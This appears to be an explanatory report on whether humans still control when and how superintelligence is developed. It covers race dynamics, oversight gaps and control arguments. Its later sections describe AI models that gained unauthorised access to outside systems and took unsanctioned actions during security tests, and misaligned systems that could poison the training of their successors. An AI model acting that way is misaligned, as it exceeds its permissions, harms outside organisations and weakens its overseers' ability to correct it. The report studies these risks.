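# Human control over the timing and direction of superintelligence development

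## The question and where AI development stands

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it yet, but several of the world's richest companies are trying to. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) noted a marked rise in the number of explicit efforts to build it, citing OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Meta, Alibaba and Safe Superintelligence, a start-up whose only intended product is superintelligence. Microsoft also has a superintelligence team, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*.

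OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) gave as the company's first reason for building the technology that it would lead to a much better world than people can now imagine. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by 30 November 2026 OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman were writing that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that takes away humanity's control over its own future. Their statement presupposes that somebody can choose not to build it. It is an open question whether anybody can, and whether people would notice in time if they were about to lose that ability.

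### What control means, and whose

Control over timing exists if some identifiable people could choose to bring forward or delay superintelligence by a meaningful amount. Control over direction exists if some identifiable people could change which capabilities, designs and safeguards developers work on, and in what order. Both depend on what would happen if people chose differently, so evidence from their current choices is hard to interpret. Companies that keep training bigger models may still be able to stop, and a company that is happy with the current pace may be unable to change it.

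"A meaningful amount" is imprecise, and probably has to be. Six weeks may be plenty of time to tighten security around one model but far too little to negotiate a treaty.

Control over AI development could rest with companies, governments or humanity as a whole. These correspond to the commercial, national and human perspectives that Altman and Brockman use in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the text of that November statement. A company's management decides what the company trains. A government can in principle bind every company on its territory, but not those abroad. Humanity as a whole has no decision-making body, so it has to exercise control through others, such as a group of governments that have signed an agreement. In a 2023 statement, OpenAI said that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds of AI systems, but admitted that it did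 not know how to design a mechanism for this. The 2026 proposal has a similar gap. As Constantin points out, it leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but doesn't specify where the first limit should be or who would check that companies respect it.

Control over timing could also rest largely with the management of a single firm, which few people would welcome. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Altman told employees in the autumn of 2026 about three possible outcomes, including one in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which AI runs.

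The definitions are easiest to test on a chief executive who can halt one company but not its rivals. Her power to delay superintelligence is roughly the size of her company's lead. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, took a chief executive's control over timing for granted, responding to Altman's call for limits on superintelligence with "If only there was someone who could do something about it." Suppose a chief executive's company would have built superintelligence in January 2029 and its closest rival in July. If she halts her company for good, the world gains six months. If the rivals are level with her, it gains almost nothing. The delay could be longer if the rivals had relied on her company's ideas or if her example persuades them to stop too, and shorter if her investors and researchers move to a rival. A front-runner can bring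 the date forward alone, however. So where several companies are near the front, any one of them may be able to hasten superintelligence, but a long delay requires all of them to take part.

She has more power over direction. She chooses what her company builds first and with what safeguards, and if it stays ahead, the first superintelligence will reflect those choices. If she halts development, she gives up this power. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives much the same assessment, that one lab could pause immediately but this would mostly change who is in front.

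Actual pauses have been more modest than the one in the example. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company was delaying its next big training run by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits what its makers intend), Landymore reports. This delay changes one company's schedule, but whether it changes when superintelligence is developed depends on what other developers do in the meantime. Even within one company, a restriction can change the direction of work more than its pace. When OpenAI restricted experiments on its Astra model in August 2026, extra work on other models offset about 85% of the drop in hardware use within a week, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

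This report concerns control over the development of superintelligence, which is different from control over a finished system. Control over a finished system is the ability to make an AI do what its operators want and to switch it off. Either kind of control can exist without the other. A government might freely choose when superintelligence is built and then be unable to switch it off, while a race that nobody could slow might still produce a system that does exactly what its owners tell it to.

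How much each kind of control matters depends on what one expects superintelligence to do. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" think that the first to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over everyone else and that its operators will be able to keep it under control, so it matters greatly to them who builds it first. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" expect humanity to lose control of such a system and then die out or permanently lose its power. If they are right, control over development is nearly the only control worth having, because people will have none once the system is built. Under the "replacement doctrine", AI takes over much of the work that people now do without overturning the economic and political order, so the exact date matters much less.

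### Thresholds, tipping points and points of no return

People who think humans could lose control over AI development usually point to the automation of AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. This makes recursive self-improvement possible, in which AI systems help build better successors, which in turn help build theirs, with or without human participation. Anthropic uses the term more narrowly, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says this has not happened yet. Recursive self-improvement in the broader sense is already under way. Some of the disagreement about whether it has begun is probably only a difference in definition.

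Three further terms are easy to confuse. A threshold is a level of a measurable quantity at which a process changes behaviour, for instance from slowing down to speeding up. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a process continues without further outside push. A point of no return is the last moment at which people could still stop or redirect the process.

A pan of oil on a lit stove illustrates the difference between a threshold, a tipping point and a point of no return. The oil crosses a threshold when it begins to smoke. The change is visible, but the oil will cool if the cook turns off the gas. The oil reaches a tipping point at a much higher temperature, when it catches fire and keeps burning even with the gas off. The cook can still smother the flames with a lid. The point of no return comes a minute or two later, just before the fire spreads to the cupboards and nothing in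 the kitchen can put it out.

If the cook instead lights the stove, forgets about it, locks up the empty house and boards a plane, the point of no return comes when the cabin door closes, before there is any smoke. The temperatures at which oil smokes and burns are properties of the oil, but the point of no return depends on who is in the kitchen and whether they have a lid.

The best-known candidate for a threshold in AI is a value of 1 for the "returns to research effort", which measures whether research yields gains fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) discuss this threshold in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and warn that the window for action may close once an intelligence explosion (years of AI progress compressed into months or less) begins. But a value above 1 does not set off an explosion while people still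 do an essential part of the work, so it is more like an underlying condition than a point in time.

The point of no return could also come well before any acceleration. Anthropic argues that a credible pause would require developers in several countries to verify that the others had stopped, and comparable arrangements for weapons took decades to build. If stopping AI development requires a similar arrangement, the last chance to start building it could pass while progress still looks ordinary.

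### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described a general version of this difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out his two conditions for avoiding a technology's harm: people must know that the technology is or will be harmful, and they must be able to change it. Often at least one condition is missing. Early on, people can change a technology easily, but they know too little about its effects to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling) quotes him on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

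Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today the effects are obvious, but the car is very hard to change because so many other things have grown up around it and would have to change too. Waiting for better information doesn't solve this problem. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, the effects of a technology only become evident as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in economic and social life, and these same steps make it hard to change.

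Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless, and favoured decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo easily. He advised keeping options open, and Genus and Stirling add that many small units keep more options open than a few very large ones with specialised, expensive infrastructure. AI development has moved towards the few very large ones.

Croy has a good objection to this remedy. Being able to correct mistakes takes money and time, and nobody can tell how much to spend on it without some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, so correction cannot replace prediction. Croy's own answer is that prediction is a matter of degree. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908, and for many technologies people can foresee some of the consequences while there is still time to act.

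That seems right, and AI in 2026 is surely one of the cases in between. But superintelligence may make late control even harder than Collingridge described. Late control of cars is expensive, but if AI development could carry itself forward faster than people can respond, late control might be impossible. A policy of correcting mistakes as they appear works only if someone is still able to correct them. Prediction and control therefore belong to one question, because a warning is useful only if it comes while someone can still act on it, and the people who could act are unlikely to accept the losses from stopping without a warning they believe.

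### The position in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the leading frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Their public products no longer show how far the technology has advanced. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who said that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than those they have released. These models do not yet far surpass humans in virtually every field, so they are not superintelligence, but an Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. The sources also said that the models had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of this is on the record. In August Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which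 its staff used heavily for coding and generating data and which it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). For now, then, these companies can withhold models that they struggle to control, which gives them a good deal of control over development but less over the finished systems.

AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of new code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, but the company wants an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027, but Scientific American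 quoted Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, dismissing the companies' talk of recursive self-improvement as a "hype train".

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether anyone still controls the timing and direction of superintelligence development, and for how long. There are arguments about competition between developers and about people losing control of research that machines carry out. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of growth to estimate where a threshold might lie, and measurements from inside the AI companies give some indication of how close it is. The record of past forecasts, for AI and for technology in general, bears on whether anyone would recognize the threshold in advance. The last kind of evidence covers the technologies people slowed or stopped in the past, the attempts since 2023 to slow or steer AI, and the current plans for a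 slowdown.

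## Competition between developers as a reason control could fail

The race argument is the most familiar reason for doubting that anyone controls when superintelligence arrives. Each developer gains by being ahead and none can trust the others to wait, so they all go faster than any of them wants. This can happen even if no developer is reckless. It does require that the developers prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race, because a company that likes the current pace loses nothing by keeping up with it.

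In an example with two developers, each chooses whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one slows down, it gets 0. The outcome depends on the payoff to a developer that races alone.

| One developer's choice | Payoff if the other slows down | Payoff if the other races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if a lone racer gets 4 | 4 | 1 |
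| Race, if a lone racer gets 2 | 2 | 1 |

If a developer that races alone gets 4 points, racing gives each developer one point more than slowing down, whatever the other does. Even perfect trust doesn't help, because a developer that is certain its rival will slow down still does better by racing. Both developers therefore race and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by both slowing down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

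If a lone racer gets only 2, each developer does best by doing what the other does. This is a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. A developer that thinks its rival will slow down with probability p can expect 3p from slowing down and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so slowing down is better if p is more than one half. Promises and inspections may be enough to get both developers to slow down in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance by fining the lone racer.

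The developers may also disagree about how much a lone racer would gain. Suppose one expects 4 and the other expects 2. The first will race whatever the second does. If the second knows this, it will race too, because it would get 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So a single serious competitor that believes the gain is large can be enough to start a race.

### Which game developers and states are in

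Most of the evidence about real payoffs is what leaders and strategists say about the value of winning. Amadori and colleagues collected many of these statements. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that whoever controls superintelligence may well be able to seize power from everyone who lacks it. In a pitch to investors, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Dario Amodei wrote that AI companies in democracies need better models than China's "if we want to prevail". People who believe these things think they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

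Such statements are imperfect evidence, because companies write investor pitches to raise money and an essay on export controls is meant to persuade a government. The statements also rest on a specific forecast. Amadori and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who points out that the strong version of the race scenario assumes both that AI can accelerate AI research and that the leader can then keep or widen its lead indefinitely. If rivals can catch up a few months later, the leader gains much less from racing alone.

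In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) doubts that the winner would get the prize. He agrees that the motives for racing are real. Companies hope to capture a large share of the world's $100 trillion annual output by automating labour, and governments, he says, privately see a possible military revolution comparable to nuclear weapons. But he expects AI that matches or exceeds top human ability to absorb power rather than grant it to whoever built it. In the two-developer example, everyone would then get a payoff of 0 unless both slowed down, so neither could lose by slowing down. This would stop a race only if every serious competitor believed it, for the reason given above.

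The companies' recent actions are harder to interpret. Anthropic's six-week training delay did not depend on rivals doing the same, which is odd behaviour in a prisoner's dilemma. But the delay may have been only a small setback, and Anthropic needed the time for security work. Altman and Brockman's statement that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future suggests stag-hunt payoffs, but it is weak evidence because developers could easily say this in either game.

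The rivalry between states looks closer to a prisoner's dilemma than the rivalry between companies in one country does. A government can punish a company that races while others hold back, but no authority stands above the United States and China. This affects planning. Aschenbrenner, for example, would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win.

A standard objection is that developers decide again with every training run, and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players who can see each other's moves may cooperate for fear of later retaliation. But a developer who expects the next lead to be decisive has no reason to fear retaliation afterwards, so this objection also depends on how large and lasting the prize is.

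### The effects of more rivals and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams choose how much safety to give up for speed, whereas developers in the two-developer example can only slow down or race. Each of the n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

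Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters much more to the result than cutting corners.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of ε/n. The teams stop lowering their safety when the gain and the loss are equal, at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that number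 exceeds 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For µ = 2, their formulas give the following risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
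| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Information raises the risk because it lets teams judge when a gamble is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking fewer safety precautions. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The winner therefore takes fewer precautions when the runner-up is close.

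There are exceptions. Public information can be safer than private information when both enmity (e) and the importance of skill (µ) are low. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At µ = 10 and e = 1, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

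Nobody has measured µ or e for real AI companies, so the percentages are not forecasts. In the model, safety work always slows development, although in practice some of it makes a product better and easier to sell. The model also leaves out the option of agreeing to wait, so it is more informative about direction (how safely developers build) than about timing. The effects of enmity and of the number of teams still seem plausible, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging teams.

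Armstrong and colleagues' result on information complicates a joint slowdown. Developers in a stag hunt need to know that the others have stopped, but inspectors who check this may also learn how capable each developer is. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy about capabilities can hinder trust. An inspection that confirms a halt without revealing those capabilities would avoid much of the problem, if it is feasible.

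### The unilateralist's curse

Control could fail even if no developer cared about winning. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group of well-meaning agents, any one of whom can take a step that affects everybody. Suppose ten developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to go ahead with superintelligence. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. With twenty developers, that chance rises to about 88%. In general it is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is each agent's chance of error and N is the number of agents.

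This can happen even if the developers are unbiased. Their estimates may be right on average, but the most optimistic developer decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have released rabbits but hadn't.

The assumption that developers judge independently is doubtful for AI, because AI developers read the same research and hire from the same small pool of people. If their judgements agreed perfectly, the chance that at least one goes ahead would be 10% rather than 65%, and the true figure is presumably somewhere in between. However, developers who share the same judgement might all be wrong together.

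*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that people wrongly treat the unilateralist's curse as a flaw that affects any group of agents, regardless of how they reason. Bostrom and colleagues accept that sufficiently rational agents can avoid it, even without communicating. Each agent should estimate the project's value on the assumption that all the others have judged it harmful, because its own decision makes a difference only in that case. In one of their examples, if there is only one agent, it should go ahead when its estimate is above zero. With two agents, the estimate should be above 0.54, and with four, above 1, where 1 is the typical size of an agent's error.

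A chief executive who followed this advice would take her rivals' restraint as a sign that she may have underestimated the danger. But the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which she gains the most by racing while her rivals hold back.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action, and remarks that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else from doing something. The model of the curse is compatible with this view, because when a project is beneficial and many agents can each carry it out, a few overcautious ones cannot block it. Whether the curse does harm overall therefore depends on how many of the disputed projects are bad and whether people can undo the bad ones. For superintelligence, the main worry is that people may be unable to undo a bad project.

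The same arithmetic applies to attempts to stop. Bostrom and colleagues note that a single party can block a plan that requires everyone to take part, such as a treaty that takes effect only when all signatories ratify it. If a slowdown needs ten developers and each is independently 90% likely to join, the chance that all ten do is about 35%.

### The claim that technology follows its own course

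Some people make the broader claim that the course of technology is largely beyond human control. Scholars call this technological determinism, often as a criticism. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed a version he called the technological completion conjecture. He suggested that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He reasoned that neglected routes become easier as instruments and understanding improve, until even a tiny effort succeeds.

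Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop even with unlimited time, or people might be able to develop it but never do so. He also allows that funding can make some capabilities arrive sooner, that their order of arrival may matter a great deal, and that having a capability doesn't mean using it. So someone could accept the conjecture and still think that people can delay superintelligence by fifty years and choose what kind they build. The conjecture counts mainly against a permanent ban, which would have to hold while building superintelligence kept getting easier.

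Allan Dafoe describes a mechanism that could work much faster. In a February 2025 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe, then director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, responded to an old saying that technology merely opens a door by adding that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". A group that adopts a useful technology gains an advantage, and the others must adopt it too or lose resources to that group.

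Dafoe's main example is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa rulers brought the country's gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, and Japan did without firearms for roughly 200 years. In 1853 American steamships arrived, and their commander demonstrated what his cannon could do to the shore. After 15 years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. He argues that Japan had a real choice, but only while stronger foreigners left it alone.

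The case also shows that competition can take two centuries to prevail, which would be an enormous delay for superintelligence. But the sea protected Japan, and AI developers have no comparable protection.

Milner and Solstad support Dafoe's mechanism in *Technological Change and the International System*. They argue that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of new technology, because they fear attack or coercion. However, they mostly study technology that countries import from abroad, such as steamships, whose effects have already been seen. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so no one is using it to pressure others, and developers are responding to what they expect it to do. Dafoe's account allows for this, because he thinks people anticipate competitive pressure and act on it before it arrives. But an anticipated advantage may be imaginary, and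 Aguirre says the advantage expected from superintelligence is imaginary.

Many historians and sociologists of technology reject determinism altogether. When they study an invention closely, they find people with competing ideas making decisions, not an irresistible force. They worry that talk of AI's inevitable arrival keeps citizens from imagining alternatives. Dafoe thinks they confuse two scales, like someone who sees that wind causes ripples and wrongly dismisses a colleague's observation that the tides follow the moon. He adds that people who want to shape history need to know where the system will resist them, or they will waste their effort.

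That is fair, but it leaves open how strongly competition would counteract attempts to control superintelligence development. Dafoe himself says military competition has declined a lot in the modern era. His best evidence on timing is that the basic method for training neural networks existed long before it had much impact, because computing was too expensive. Once computing was cheap enough, many people could have made the same breakthroughs. If so, removing one inventor or company would change little, but limiting the supply of compute could considerably change when superintelligence is developed.

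Dafoe is also cautious about control over direction. He likes the idea of developing protective technologies early, just as people could have invented the seatbelt before the car. But steering technology onto a better path requires finding two workable paths and predicting where each leads, and both tasks are hard.

### How much time a lone stop would buy

A permanent stop by the leading developer alone would delay superintelligence by roughly the length of its lead. A temporary stop would delay it by the length of the stop or of the lead, whichever is shorter. Anthropic's six-week delay would therefore postpone superintelligence by the full six weeks only if the company were at least six weeks ahead of everyone else.

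The best rough estimate is that if the leading developer stopped alone, its competitors would catch up in months rather than years. Aschenbrenner, who thinks the prize is enormous, worries that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", and Anthropic's view that a lone pause would mostly change who is in front also implies a short lead. Both are interested parties. Comparing public products wouldn't settle the question either, because some companies keep their strongest models to themselves, so the true lead could be longer or shorter than the public one.

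Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, limit what even a larger group of companies could achieve by stopping. Suppose the leader's closest rival is three months behind and the best open-weight developer is nine months behind. If the leader stops alone, it gains about three months before a rival catches up. If all the companies with closed models stop, they gain about nine months, or more if the open-weight developer had relied on copying them or has too little compute to continue at the same pace. The companies also cannot recall open-weight models people have already downloaded.

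A leading developer's head start would shrink if AI sped up research. A rival that is three months behind at today's pace would need only six weeks to catch up if its research went twice as fast. The leader therefore has the most time to spare before the acceleration starts, when the need to stop is also hardest to prove.

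## How humans could lose control of the research process itself

In a race, people still make the decisions, even if none of them can stop without falling behind. But as AI systems do more of the research that produces better AI, decisions about what to build could pass from people to those systems. There are four main arguments for expecting this, and some require much stronger assumptions about AI than others.

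### The oversight gap

In the argument that makes the fewest assumptions, companies hand more and more of their research to AI. The people who remain see less of the work, so they have fewer chances to notice a fault, and they may eventually lose the expertise to recognise one. Meanwhile, there is more work to check. If nothing makes up for this, people end up approving models without understanding how they were built. This could happen even if the AI systems did nothing worse than make mistakes.

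*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. People have oversight of research, under the paper's definition, to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI-written code. The paper also distinguishes the oversight people achieve from the oversight they could achieve. A company may have enough staff and tools to check its AI systems' work but skip the checks to save time, and a race makes skipping them more tempting.

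Speed alone could greatly increase the need for oversight. If AI researchers work 50 times as fast as their human supervisor, they do 400 hours of work, or ten working weeks, during her eight-hour day. Chan, Padarath and colleagues add that the results may rest on mathematics new to people, and that each decision matters more if the next model is a bigger jump than the last.

They also list reasons why automation could narrow the gap. AI systems leave detailed logs, and companies can watch them continuously, which human staff would not accept. Researchers who no longer write routine code have more time for checking, if they use it for that. Programmers went through a similar change when they stopped writing machine code by hand, and their software is now far more complex but still mostly does what they intend. However, people can test a compiler, the program that translates code for the machine,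 against an exact specification, and no such specification exists for making the next model better.

The most important objection is that AI can do the checking. Anthropic already relies on AI for this. After discovering that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests, the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending five minutes on each flagged transcript and working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 380 years.

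The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew of and nothing else as serious. An earlier, narrower AI search had missed one of the four, which dated from January 2026. Anthropic found that incident only in August, after gathering transcripts for an outside reviewer. AI lets people check far more than they could alone, but they have to trust the AI that does the checking. If it comes from the same family as the AI under review, the two may share blind spots. Chan, Winter and colleagues regard reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem, and note that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee.

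### Why steady progress can outrun safeguards

An oversight gap doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, compare two quantities that change over time t:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Let C_AI be the capability of AI systems to take consequential actions, and C_control be people's combined capacity to understand, monitor, restrain and interrupt those systems. Suppose C_AI starts at 40 and rises by 10 points a year, while C_control starts at 60 and rises by 4. After t years, the gap C_AI − C_control is −20 + 6t, so AI capability overtakes human control after three years and four months, even though both grow at a constant rate.

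During those first three years the gap grows every month, but control still exceeds capability. A growing gap therefore doesn't prove that people have lost control, or even that they will, since they may start investing more in safeguards. A constant gap isn't reassuring either if capability already exceeds control.

Safeguards usually respond to what people have already seen, so they lag behind AI capability. Suppose developers always build safeguards that would have been adequate for the AI of L years ago, plus a safety margin of m points. If capability grows by g points a year, the gap between current capability and what the safeguards can handle is gL − m. With a lag of six months, a margin of 8 points and growth of 10 points a year, the gap is −3, so the safeguards are adequate. If growth doubles to 20 points a year, the gap becomes +2 and the safeguards are inadequate, even though developers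 build them just as fast as before.

The equation can help people think about the problem, but Sienicki and Sienicki point out that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so nobody can calculate when the gap will pass zero. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that in practice researchers also have no agreed way to test whether more capable models would try to weaken people's control or take over. Companies publish results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on the tests.

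### Faults that pass from one model to the next

Later tests may catch many random mistakes, but it would be worse if a misaligned system helped to build its successors and passed its aims on to them. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of later ones in this way. An "aim" here is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably tends towards, and implies no feelings or wishes.

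The argument holds only if a company gives a misaligned system a real part in building the next model, and the system can influence how that model behaves and tends to do so. Reviewers must also miss the influence, and it must survive the rest of the new model's training.

Companies already give AI systems such a role. Chan, Winter and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that its agents run code "used in training, evaluating, and securing future models". It is much less clear whether those systems are misaligned in a lasting way. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) judged most models of the time "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

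An AI system may be unable to reliably give its successor the aims it wants, since its developers cannot do this reliably either. But if it weakened the safety tests, the next model could still end up with aims that nobody had chosen. A model that grades its successor's answers during training could also pass on a bias, even if it had no tendency to preserve itself.

Faults that reproduce themselves have a precedent in ordinary software. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler with a hidden flaw. When people used it to build a new version of itself, the flaw reappeared, although it was nowhere in the source code they could read.

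Each new generation also gives reviewers another chance to catch the fault. If they had an independent 50% chance each time, the fault would survive four generations only about 6% of the time. But the chances are not independent if affected models do the reviewing. A company could reduce this problem by having people, or models with a different training history, check the most important steps.

### The 2026 incidents and METR's review

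Several incidents in 2026 bear on whether AI systems stay within the limits people set. OpenAI agents and Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and that the actions had effects on real people and organisations.

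People disagree about how to interpret this. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, describe OpenAI's agents as "breaking loose". Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, considers such talk an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides the important issues. Anthropic first wrote to Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test, but later walked the letter back (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security but also two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

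That last explanation seems the most useful. A system that does harm to finish a task has exceeded its instructions, whatever one calls it. But the incidents are poor evidence that models have lasting aims they would try to pass on. In the four cases Anthropic itself found, the testers had also told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, so its behaviour there may be a poor guide to what it would do if it knew its actions were real.

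In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* notes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affected their behaviour everywhere and that its tests had missed. If they did have such misalignment, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that it would mitigate catastrophic harm. Avoiding such harm therefore depends heavily on whether this kind of misalignment is absent.

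METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published a review of this argument in October. The reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

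The review was fairly light. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing and the conclusions did not change. The reviewers agreed that the situation was acceptable, but in terms of the gap equation, their reason was that C_AI was still low, not that C_control was high. That reason will stop holding as the models improve.

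METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May. It accepted that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker Anthropic models automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this and relied partly on its own tests. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

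### "Control Inversion"

Anthony Aguirre's view that superintelligence would absorb power rather than grant it rests on a longer argument in his essay *Control Inversion* (2025). He considers five properties necessary for meaningful human control of an AI system:

- comprehensibility, so that people can understand what the system is doing and why;
- goal modification, so that they can change what it pursues;
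- behavioural boundaries that it will not cross;
- decision override, so that they can reverse particular choices;
- emergency shutdown.

Aguirre argues that people could not keep control of a superintelligence. He sees control as adversarial because a system will tend to do worse at its goal if people change that goal or switch the system off. People would therefore be in a contest with something faster and better at strategy. He thinks control would fail even if the system were perfectly aligned, because its reasoning would be too fast and complex for people to meaningfully direct it. Competition between companies makes this worse by rewarding those that hand decisions to AI.

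This argument is mainly about finished systems, but it applies to development as soon as companies use such systems as researchers. If nobody can redirect or overrule the AI that designs the next model, nobody controls what that model will be. People could lose control this way before superintelligence exists if the systems doing the research are already too fast and complex to follow.

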